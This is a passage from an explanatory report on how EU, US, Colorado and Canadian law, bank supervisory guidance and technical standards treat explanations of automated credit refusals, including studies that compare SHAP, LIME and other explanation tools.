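Even a finished set of standards would leave Article 86 without detail. For high-risk systems, the presumption of compliance covers the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, such as technical documentation, logs, instructions and human oversight, but not the deployer's explanation to the affected person. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying the Act. The July amendments added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to the topics these guidelines must cover, but did not add Article 86, so guidance on that article is optional.

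### Ten explanation methods scored against the Act

In a study published in April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues try to supply some of this detail by examining which explanation methods best fit each provision. They collected 30 surveys of explainable AI published since 2022, normally with at least ten citations. Together the surveys described more than 100 methods, and the study focuses on the roughly 9% that appeared in at least ten surveys.

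The study scores ten methods, including SHAP, LIME and Anchors. Two others, CEM and DiCE, look for changes to the input that would alter the output. Surrogate decision trees, RuleFit and RuleSHAP build a substitute model from decision trees or if-then rules. PDP and ICE draw curves of how the output varies with an input. The study leaves out interpretable models used directly for decisions, so it does not score showing someone the lending formula itself.

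Each method was rated from 1 to 5 on seven properties: three for faithfulness, two for robustness and two for complexity. The weights follow the legal expert's reading of the Act: 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for an optional one and 0.5 for a partial one. Five of the properties count for Article 86.

| Property | Weight | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that influenced the output | 1 | 5 | 2 |
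| Omits no input that influenced it | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Stays stable when the input changes slightly | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Is short | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The formula divides the ratings by five, takes a weighted average within each of the three groups, and then averages the groups. For SHAP:

- Faithfulness: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.00
- Robustness: (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.80
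- Complexity: 0.60
- Overall: (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

The same calculation gives LIME 0.40 for faithfulness, 0.20 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity, with an overall score of 0.40. A method's scope and timing must also fit the legal duty. The study excludes LIME from Article 11, which requires a description of the whole system before anyone uses it, because LIME explains single outputs after the system produces them.

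SHAP scores highest for all three groups of provisions, with 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11. LIME is not in the top three for any group. For Article 86, Anchors is second with 0.68 and RuleSHAP third with 0.67. The published ratings give CEM and DiCE exactly the same score as RuleSHAP, but the top-three list includes only one of the three tied methods. Leaving out DiCE matters because it could show the plumber that both facts had to change.

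These numbers are less exact than they look. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then checked them against the literature and changed every one. The final ratings are therefore expert judgements, though ChatGPT's drafts may have influenced them. The researchers did not run the ten methods on a common set of models and measure the results. They acknowledge that the ratings are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The lowest possible score is 0.20, not zero.

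They tested the ranking by moving the legal weights up or down by as much as 0.2, and the order did not change. But they did not vary the ratings, which are the weaker part of the ranking. If SHAP's two ratings for faithfulness fell from 5 to 3, its overall score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, and Anchors would rank first.

These ratings could reasonably be lowered. The top rating for faithfulness assumes exact Shapley values, and approximations can be less faithful, according to the study. Depending on the version of SHAP and the reference case, even exact values can assign importance to an input the model never uses, as Sundararajan and Najmi found, or leave the payment record out of the refusal letter. SHAP's rating therefore depends on choices that neither the score nor the Act specifies.

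The study sets out the legal demands more convincingly than it ranks methods. For example, it shows that an explanation for the plumber should be short while the technical file should be detailed, so one document is unlikely to serve both purposes. A lawyer who disagrees with a weight can change it and see the effect. The authors plan to test the scores on real systems, which could also show whether people understand explanations from the highest-ranked methods.

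### Open wording or thresholds

The phrase "clear and meaningful" has to cover explanations for a refused borrower, a rejected job applicant and a student who disputes an exam mark. These people need different information, and methods of producing it keep changing. If legislators had prescribed a method in 2024, companies might have had to keep using it after researchers found a better one. Courts can also specify what open-ended terms require, as the CJEU did with "meaningful" in the GDPR.

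But that ruling came more than five years after CK first won in court. Meanwhile, a lender that wants to comply has to guess what the law requires, while others can send a vague letter and wait for someone to sue. An authority may also hesitate to impose a fine when the law does not define a sufficient explanation.

A numerical threshold would be easier to audit, but it would not protect everyone. If the law required explanations to match the model in 95% of cases, 500 of 10,000 refused borrowers could still receive a wrong explanation. That error rate might be tolerable in a product test, but Article 86 gives each person a right to an explanation, however accurate the others are. A high score would not guarantee a useful explanation either, since an attribution that omits a borrower's payment record can pass a common test of faithfulness.

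Thresholds suit Articles 11 and 13 better because those duties concern the system as a whole. A harmonised standard could require the software company to report how often its explanation tool matches the model, for which groups of people, and using which reference case. It could also set a minimum match rate for each use, higher for credit than for less serious decisions.

For Article 86, a rule about what an explanation must contain would be more useful than a percentage. The Commission could advise deployers to state at least one set of changes that would have reversed the decision, and to test those changes on the model before sending the letter. The lender would then have to mention both income and payment record, and an auditor could confirm the statement by entering R = 1 and P = 1. The rule should also cover changes that the person cannot make, such as being younger, because these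 can support a discrimination claim.

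## Reasons for refused credit in United States law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion and other grounds, and gave applicants a right to know why they were refused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

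A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Regulation B does not accept a statement that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards, so the letter reading "score 0, minimum 60", which satisfied NIST's first principle, would break American law.

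The duty applies whether a person, a model or both made the decision, so the lender cannot avoid it by arguing that its managers chose the points. It also covers business credit, though some details differ. The self-employed plumber, who could rely only on Article 86 in Europe, would have a right to reasons in the United States.

Only the lender is legally responsible for the notice. An applicant can sue the lender for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and federal agencies can also act against it. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application and the notice for 25 months, so an examiner can compare the two. But Regulation B does not require a software company to tell the lender how a model works, so the lender again depends on its contract with the company for that information.

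### What the notice contains

Regulation B's sample forms list reasons that a lender can tick, including "Length of employment", "Length of residence" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". None of these fits the refused applicant's income problem, because the lending model scores whether income is regular and ignores its amount. The lender would have to write its own reason, such as "no regular income".

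The rules on choosing and wording reasons are in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation of Regulation B. ECOA protects a lender that follows the official interpretation in good faith, so these comments carry more weight than ordinary guidance. They set no fixed number of reasons but state that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

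A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". The refused applicant's notice could therefore list only "regularity of income" and "payment record" as reasons. The applicant would learn which two inputs counted against them, but not that both had to be satisfactory for approval.

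If a loan officer helps decide an application that is also scored, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses credit, the applicant should receive the officer's reasons. If the score falls into a grey band and the officer then refuses, the notice must include reasons from both stages.

### Which reasons count as principal

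The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a points-based score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

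Suppose the lender has 100 applicants. Thirty have a regular income and a clean payment record, 10 have only the income, 50 have only the clean record, and 10 have neither. The lender splits the 20 bonus points equally between the two facts. Nobody can score between 60 and 89 in this model, so the applicants nearest the pass mark are those who score 90.

| Comparison group | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on payment record | Acceptable under the comment? |
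|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants nearest above the pass mark | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| All 100 applicants | 19 | 27 | Yes |
| Applicants with a regular income only | 40 | 0 | Probably not |

The two accepted methods put the reasons in opposite orders. The lender can state both reasons here, but when a model has hundreds of inputs and the notice has room for only four reasons, which ones the applicant sees depends on the order.

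The last comparison would leave the payment record out of the notice, even though that record was enough by itself for a refusal. It matches neither method accepted under Regulation B, and its result differs from both. This old American comment is therefore more precise about the choice of reference case than any of the newer European texts.

Of the two accepted methods, comparing the applicant with people near the pass mark is closer to the rule Shanklin and colleagues propose for refusals. The other method compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, including those the lender refused. If most applicants had poor payment records, a poor record would barely fall below that average and might drop off the list of reasons, even though it led to the refusal.

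Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. The 20 bonus points belong to neither factor alone. If the lender assigned all 20 to the payment record, the shortfalls against approved applicants would become 40 for income and 50 for the payment record, which reverses their order. Complex models can contain thousands of such interactions, and the comment has no rule for dividing their points among the factors.

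### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendments

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, issued in May 2022, it said that a model's complexity does not excuse missing or vague reasons. It also told lenders to validate any explanation method that only approximates the model, but did not specify how.

The second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample forms. A lender could not tick the nearest reason on the list if the actual reason was different or more specific. For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The Financial Brand's *Banks* quotes the CFPB's director at the time, Rohit Chopra, as warning that AI was expanding both the data lenders use and the possible reasons for refusal.

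The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons remained, but the instruction to validate explanation methods has no counterpart in the comments on notices. An examiner can still object to a false reason, but lenders have less warning that they should test the software that produces it. (Bank supervisors have separate expectations about validating models.)

A final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 makes three major changes to Regulation B, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026). It removes liability for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, but the first change affects what applicants can do with those reasons. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected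 group. If irregular income were more common in one ethnic group, an applicant refused because of it might previously have argued under ECOA that the lender could assess risk just as well with a fairer measure. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not allow such claims. A lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026).

### Testing commercial explanation tools

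Testing can partly answer whether software can find the principal reasons in a complex model. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools that companies were selling to lenders. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, ran the study with researchers at Stanford. Seven companies took part, six of them in the work on refusal notices.

The data came from a credit bureau and covered Americans between 2009 and 2017. The researchers built a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network, each with 44 inputs. They then used the full set of 652 inputs to build two complex models, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. The XGBoost model ranked a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter about 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.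 One would expect a smaller gap from Rudin's argument about tabular data, although the logistic regression also had far fewer inputs.

The researchers then took 3,000 credit card applicants whose chance of default was above 10% according to the XGBoost model, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to produce four reasons for each applicant. The researchers also added open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, which brought the total to nine sets of reasons.

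Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues tested faithfulness indirectly in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant with similar values on the four named inputs and checked whether the model refused that person too. If it approved them, something other than the four reasons must have mattered. Second, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and counted how many refusals became approvals. They ran both tests on four randomly chosen inputs for comparison.

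| How the four inputs were chosen | Similar applicants approved, complex models | Similar applicants approved, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, complex models | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest shares counting against the applicant | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

For the complex models, these SHAP tools clearly found inputs connected with the refusals, while LIME did little better than chance. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, perhaps because it uses a weighted sum to approximate a model, and the logistic regression already contains a weighted sum.

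Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contributions, whether these counted for or against the applicant. With one of them, the complex models approved 24% of the similar applicants. A tool set up this way can list a fact in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal, which would make the notice false.

The tools often gave different reasons. When two of the better SHAP tools explained the same complex model, they shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons. Two LIME tools shared an average of 0.3. For the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for SHAP and 1.1 for LIME.

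Blattner and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between the better tools disappears once related inputs are grouped, as lenders do when they turn model inputs into reasons for a notice. But this result depends heavily on how the inputs are grouped. Grouping them by type of information, such as credit use or severe delinquency, raised agreement only from 1.8 to about 2.3 reasons out of four. Agreement reached 3.1 with just four categories based on the loan product, such as "mortgage" and "credit card", but "credit card" would hardly be a specific reason to give in a notice.

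Two lenders could therefore use the same model with reputable software from different companies, and their notices to the same applicant could differ in about half the reasons. The CFPB's comment allows any method with "substantially similar" results but does not define the phrase, so an examiner would have trouble deciding whether either notice was unacceptable.

The study has other limits. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some input descriptions from the companies, so they could not test how lenders turn model inputs into the wording of a notice. The applicants were a random sample of those above the 10% line, and some were very far from approval. The researchers also did not test inherently interpretable models as an alternative. The tools have had several years to improve, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

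### Reasons that do not lead to approval

Even with the better SHAP tools, the complex models would have rejected 87% of the applicants after their four inputs were changed. Complex models spread their weight over hundreds of inputs, so four seldom account for enough of the risk to change the decision.

In a separate task, Blattner and colleagues asked the companies for realistic changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, preferably no more than four. For the XGBoost model, the proposals averaged 62 changes and succeeded for 36% of applicants. The most successful tool succeeded for 98%, but with an average of 235 changes per person. For the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes each, though about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

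For about a third of applicants, the changes a company suggested involved none of the inputs it had cited as reasons for the refusal. The later *Feature Responsiveness Scores* reported more encouraging results for single changes, but it used a different model and different applicants.

Regulation B does not require lenders to give such advice. The reasons it requires serve other purposes, including exposing discrimination and helping people find errors in their credit files. An applicant who reads "payment record" and has never missed a payment knows what to check. But an applicant whose file is accurate may wrongly conclude that a steady job will secure approval, find one, and be refused again for "payment record".

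The official comments do not prohibit the lender from adding, "We would have approved you with both." This would take almost no effort for a model with two inputs, and it would bring the notice close to the explanation the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The FinRegLab results suggest that lenders with very complex models would often struggle to write an equally short sentence that was true and described changes the applicant could achieve. A law requiring such a sentence would give lenders a strong reason to use simpler models.

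### Colorado's new statute

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay the new law.

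The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. It defines the technology broadly enough to include the lending model whether a computer or a manager chose the points. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. It must also tell people how to request more details, such as the system's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used, and how to get wrong data corrected or request a human review.

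The 2024 law would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, much as ECOA does, but the new law does not expressly require this. An employer could write, "Our system ranked your application, and we did not interview anyone with a low rank." That describes the system's role but not why the rank was low. The new law does require a human reviewer to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, so the reviewer may learn reasons that the applicant does not.

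Morrison Foerster (2026) lists other duties that disappeared with the 2024 law, including risk programmes, impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers must still give deployers the information reasonably necessary for their notices, and say so if they withhold any. This makes the lender less dependent on the software company, but only for information the notices require. A developer could argue that the lender can describe the system's role without the formula.

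Refused borrowers keep their federal right to reasons, and Colorado adds opportunities for correction and review. Under the Colorado statute, a lender that sends the federal notice complies with the state's notice rules only if that notice also meets the state's requirements, a condition that the law firm Cooley's summary omits. A lender that gave only "regularity of income" and "payment record" as reasons would have to add that it had used a scoring system and explain how to obtain the other information and exercise the state rights.

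Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation. The statute gives refused borrowers no new right to sue over a missing state notice, although they can sue over a missing federal one. It also requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on how deployers should describe a system's role. Detailed rules could make the employer's one-sentence letter unacceptable, but the statute does not instruct the attorney general to restore the requirement to give principal reasons.

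## How bank supervisors treat models that are hard to explain

A bank whose credit model underestimates defaults loses money, and a large enough error could make it fail. Supervisors therefore expect a bank to understand its models even if no customer asks about them. The bank's own reviewers and managers receive the explanation first, and the supervisor can then ask for it. An applicant who is refused credit has to rely on credit law for an explanation.

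### The American guidance of 2011

For 15 years the main American text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It deals with model risk and does not use the word "explainability". Model risk is the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. For example, a bank would be misusing a sound consumer credit model if it applied it to business loans.

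The guidance relies on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. They need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. For example, a reviewer has little incentive to find faults if their bonus depends on lending volume, and too little influence if the head of lending can ignore them.

Much of this challenge takes place through validation, which has three parts:

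- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions, and the evidence for them.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check that the data and code are still correct, that the model still suits current conditions, and how its results compare with those of other models.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare its predictions with what happened, including in a period that the developers did not use to build it.

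The bank also keeps an inventory of its models, and each model has an owner who is accountable for its use and performance. The documentation should let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. This is close to a duty to explain, but it applies to the model as a whole, not to the refusal of a particular application.

Validation fits Bovens's definition of accountability fairly well. Developers have to justify their model to someone who can question it, and the bank's risk-control staff can restrict its use. The reviewers work for the same bank as the developers, which is a weakness, so the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted internal auditors to check whether reviewers had the right incentives to report problems.

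### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but no longer calls for a review of every model at least once a year. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

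The new guidance covers ordinary predictive AI, such as a neural network that scores borrowers. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical evidence that a model is conceptually sound. Explanation tools therefore have a recognised place in validation, but the guidance sets no minimum quality for them.

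American banks also lost a more specific instruction when the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 2021 handbook on the subject, along with its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), when a model's soundness was difficult to evaluate, the handbook required a decision on whether the model was explainable enough for its use.

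The definition of a model has also narrowed to "complex" quantitative methods and now excludes simple arithmetic, so a bank could argue that the two-input points score is not a model. It makes sense to spend less effort on a formula that anyone can follow, but a bank that exempted the score from validation might never notice that it treats newcomers like people who have missed payments.

In November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that fills part of the gap on generative and agentic AI. The framework covers credit decisions and calls the technology "Super Intelligence", in line with September's executive order (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when rating a system's risk. The framework creates no enforceable standards.

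State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Federal examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

It is less clear what happens when a bank gives a poor answer. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

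### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada has moved towards more detailed guidance. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. During the consultation, institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added guidance covering the whole life of a model.

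| Stage | What OSFI expects on explainability |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The owner considers how much explainability the use requires, and whether a black box needs other controls |
| Development | The bank sets requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the effect on customers |
| Review | An independent reviewer may assess whether the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use |
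| Deployment | The bank reviews the requirements again and passes explanations to the "appropriate stakeholders" |

How much work this involves depends on the model's risk rating, which the bank bases on factors such as the size of the portfolio, the model's complexity, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. A higher rating should mean more frequent and thorough reviews, fuller documentation, closer monitoring and approval by someone more senior. The bank can exempt a model with negligible risk from most of this work, but has to approve and track the exemption.

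The new Canadian guideline's definition of a model is much wider than the American one. The previous Canadian guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, as DWW notes, while the new one applies to anything that processes input data to generate results. Both the points score and a language model that drafted recommendations on loans would count.

OSFI sets no test for "appropriately explainable". A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if compensating controls are in place, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it. The second option could let a persuasive head of lending put an unexplained model into use without added protection. OSFI defines a model's stakeholders as those involved in its lifecycle, use and governance, such as developers, users and lawyers, which leaves out borrowers.

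### Waivers for less explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. They reviewed six guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States, including the American text of 2011 and a draft of E-23. Only a couple mentioned explainability, but most assumed it by expecting managers to understand a model and reviewers to judge whether its design was sound. (They use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, the reverse of NIST's usage.)

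A deep neural network has difficulty meeting these expectations because thousands of its internal values interact, and nobody can conclusively trace an output to particular combinations of inputs. Even if a developer documents every calculation, a reviewer may still be unable to say why the network refused someone. Explanation tools help, but there is no accepted measure of whether their results are correct or complete. Supervisors also need to decide what counts as a change to a model that updates itself as new data arrive. Opacity also raises a model's risk rating, which brings stricter scrutiny, so the models that are hardest to explain face the greatest demand for explanation.

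The paper suggests that supervisors could sometimes waive part of this demand. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones and fall only a little short of the standard for explainability. The bank would add safeguards, such as frequent tests for consistent results, closer monitoring, human oversight and automatic shutdown in extreme conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the waiver to certain kinds of lending or set a stricter minimum for the results.

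The objection to these safeguards is that they could reassure people while leaving an unexplained error in place. A network that wrongly treats every newcomer as a likely defaulter will do so consistently and pass a consistency test. The error produces nothing extreme, so it doesn't trigger the automatic stop. A loan officer who sees only the score has little reason to overrule it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite a warning from insurance supervisors that unwarranted or unlawful patterns can go undetected in hard-to-explain models.

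They reply that a ban also has drawbacks, because a bank limited to simpler models may manage its risks less well and give its customers worse service. The waiver would also be narrow. If a model's failure could seriously harm consumers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly after finding a flaw.

This is a good reply for a model that predicts how much cash customers will withdraw next week, because the bank soon learns whether the prediction was right. It is much weaker for refused loans. The bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a flaw in the refusals may not appear in its figures. The condition of significantly better performance is also open to argument, because the paper doesn't specify how large the improvement must be, so it is unclear whether a gap such as the five percentage points in the FinRegLab study is enough.

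### A neural network in place of the points score

Suppose a bank with more than $30 billion in assets buys a neural network to replace the points score. The network uses R, P and 38 other facts to predict an applicant's chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. A validator working from the 2011 guidance and E-23 would start with the software company's documents, which should cover the intended use, design, details of the training data, test results and known limitations. The bank would then create an inventory entry, which under E-23 might include the following.

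| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Reviewer and approver | Validation team; model risk committee |
| Origin and version | Software company, version 1.0 |
| Risk rating | High, because it affects customers and is hard to explain |
| Approved use | Consumer loans up to $20,000 |
| Limitation | Little evidence about newcomers |
| Next review | In six months |

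The bank's own loans would be poor training data. The points score approved only applicants with both a regular income and a clean payment record, so unless loan officers made exceptions, the bank has no repayment history for the other three kinds of applicant. The company would need data from elsewhere, and the validator would have to check that the borrowers in that data resembled the bank's applicants.

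In a sensitivity test, the validator changes the inputs and checks how the output changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended changing several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions, such as the one behind the old model's 20 bonus points. A computer can easily test all 780 pairs of 40 inputs. But even if each input had only two possible values, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible applicants, too many for the validator to test.

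The validator could compare the two models on 1,000 past applicants and might find 60 whom the network would approve but the points score refused. These cases deserve a closer look, though the difference does not show which model is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence, because if both models refuse newcomers, they may share the same mistake. The 2011 guidance warns that a close match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

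Under E-23, the validator would also assess whether the network's outputs were explainable enough for credit decisions. A sensible test would be to enter the changes that, according to an explanation tool, would have led to approval, and check whether the network then approves the application. But the bank sets the explainability requirement itself, and neither E-23 nor the American texts contain a rule for choosing the reference case, so a tool that omitted the payment record could still pass.

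**Outcomes.** Suppose the network gives each of 2,000 approved borrowers a 5% chance of default. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number should fall between about 81 and 119 in 95% of such groups. If 150 defaulted, the bank should investigate, and would probably need to recalibrate or rebuild the network. Loan officers' overrides give a little evidence about applicants the network would have refused. If officers approved 40 newcomers against the network's advice and 38 repaid, the network may be misjudging newcomers, although the officers presumably chose the most promising ones.

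Until that question was settled, the validator could recommend that an officer consider each newcomer's application instead of letting the network decide it. The bank also needs a fallback in case the network fails or the company withdraws it. OSFI advises banks to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback, and the points score would suit this well because staff can calculate it on paper. Staff would have to keep collecting R and P and check that 60 was still a sensible pass mark.

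All this would be ordinary good practice for a large American bank, and the 2026 guidance supports most of it. But supervisors would not criticise a bank merely for skipping the steps the guidance describes.

### Who benefits from the review

Validation has an advantage over most of the laws in the earlier sections because it normally happens before the bank uses the model to refuse anyone. CK spent years in court to learn how a score worked, while a validator can ask the developer in the first week. The bank also knows who owns the model, who reviewed it and who approved it, and an examiner can question each of them.

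The work is expensive, however, and scaling it to the risk only partly solves the problem for small banks. The OCC clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year, and the 2026 guidance generally excludes banks with $30 billion or less in assets unless their models expose them to significant risk. This saves small banks money, but when one buys the same opaque network as a large bank, its applicants face the same errors and it has fewer people to examine the network.

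Bought-in models are difficult for large banks too. The Federal Reserve accepts that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to develop an understanding of the model. In a British survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. Supervisors handle this differently. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must treat a bought-in model that it does not fully understand as unfit for use. Taken literally, that would rule out most deep neural networks. Japan accepts validation based on the best information available, which gives a supplier little reason to disclose more.

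The refused applicant benefits only indirectly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a bank's responsibility to the customers its models affect. A validator who finds the problem with newcomers may get it fixed for all of them, including people who would never have complained. But a bank unsure about newcomers may find it cheaper to add a few percentage points to each one's predicted chance of default. The 2011 guidance treated cautious adjustments as a reasonable response to uncertainty, though no excuse for leaving a model unimproved. This adjustment would protect the bank from bad loans, but the bank would also refuse more newcomers.

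## Technical standards and test software for explainability

A bank that follows Canada's Guideline E-23 decides for itself how explainable a model must be, so its validator has no external measure to apply. Standards bodies and Singapore's government have tried to provide one. IEEE, an international association of engineers, defines levels of transparency. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have defined terms and catalogued methods for explainability, and Singapore's government has released software that tests models. All of these are voluntary, and none is a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

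### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE adopted its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems as IEEE 7001-2021. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft they helped write. They wanted to make transparency measurable in any system that makes its own decisions, from robot toys to software that recommends loans. Of the paper's 13 authors, nine worked at universities and four at companies, including NEC and Synchrony Financial, an American consumer lender.

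The draft has separate requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, each on a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. To award a level, an assessor only has to find that the system demonstrably has the required feature. Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of the users' scale for robots, which is easy to adapt to lending software.

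| Level | What a robot needs | Equivalent for the lending model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how it behaves in different circumstances | A manual for loan officers on what the scores mean |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A practice screen with invented applicants |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A button that gives the reasons for a refusal |
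| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A form where the officer changes an applicant's data and sees the new result |
| 5 | Not defined | Not defined |

Levels 3 and 4 were deliberately set beyond what most robots could do in 2021. For a scoring model, level 4 is easier than level 3 because the software only has to rerun the model with different inputs, and the result is exact. At level 3, the software has to choose which reasons to give, which raises the problem of the reference case again.

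A designer can skip levels on the users' scale, but on the investigators' scale each level includes those below it. Level 1 is a recording of the robot's surroundings, and level 2 adds a time-stamped log of its inputs and actions. Level 3 adds the robot's main decisions and a standard format, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for reading the log. For the lender, level 2 would mean keeping each applicant's R and P, which the AI Act's article on logs does not expressly require.

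A buyer or designer can set a level for each group before anyone builds the system. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company that wants to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to hospitals. It chooses only levels 1 and 2 for users, explaining that the robot has few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. An assessor starts from a finished product and records the evidence for each level. For example, an imaginary robot teddy bear reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up.

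A lender could require levels 3 and 4 for users in its contract with the software company. Suppose an assessor then presses the "why" button for the refused applicant and reads, "No regular income." The software appears to reach level 3 because the button works, even though the answer omits the payment record. A careful assessor might still object, because the draft defines transparency as the transfer of "honest" information, and Winfield and colleagues explain that false or deceptive information does not comply. But they describe no test for honesty, and an assessor without the formula could not tell that anything was missing.

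The applicant might never see the answer, because the loan officer is the user of this software and the applicant fits best in the general public category. The levels for the general public begin with a system identifying itself as a machine and go on to information about the data it collects. A lender could therefore reach level 4 for users and still send the applicant a letter that gives no reasons.

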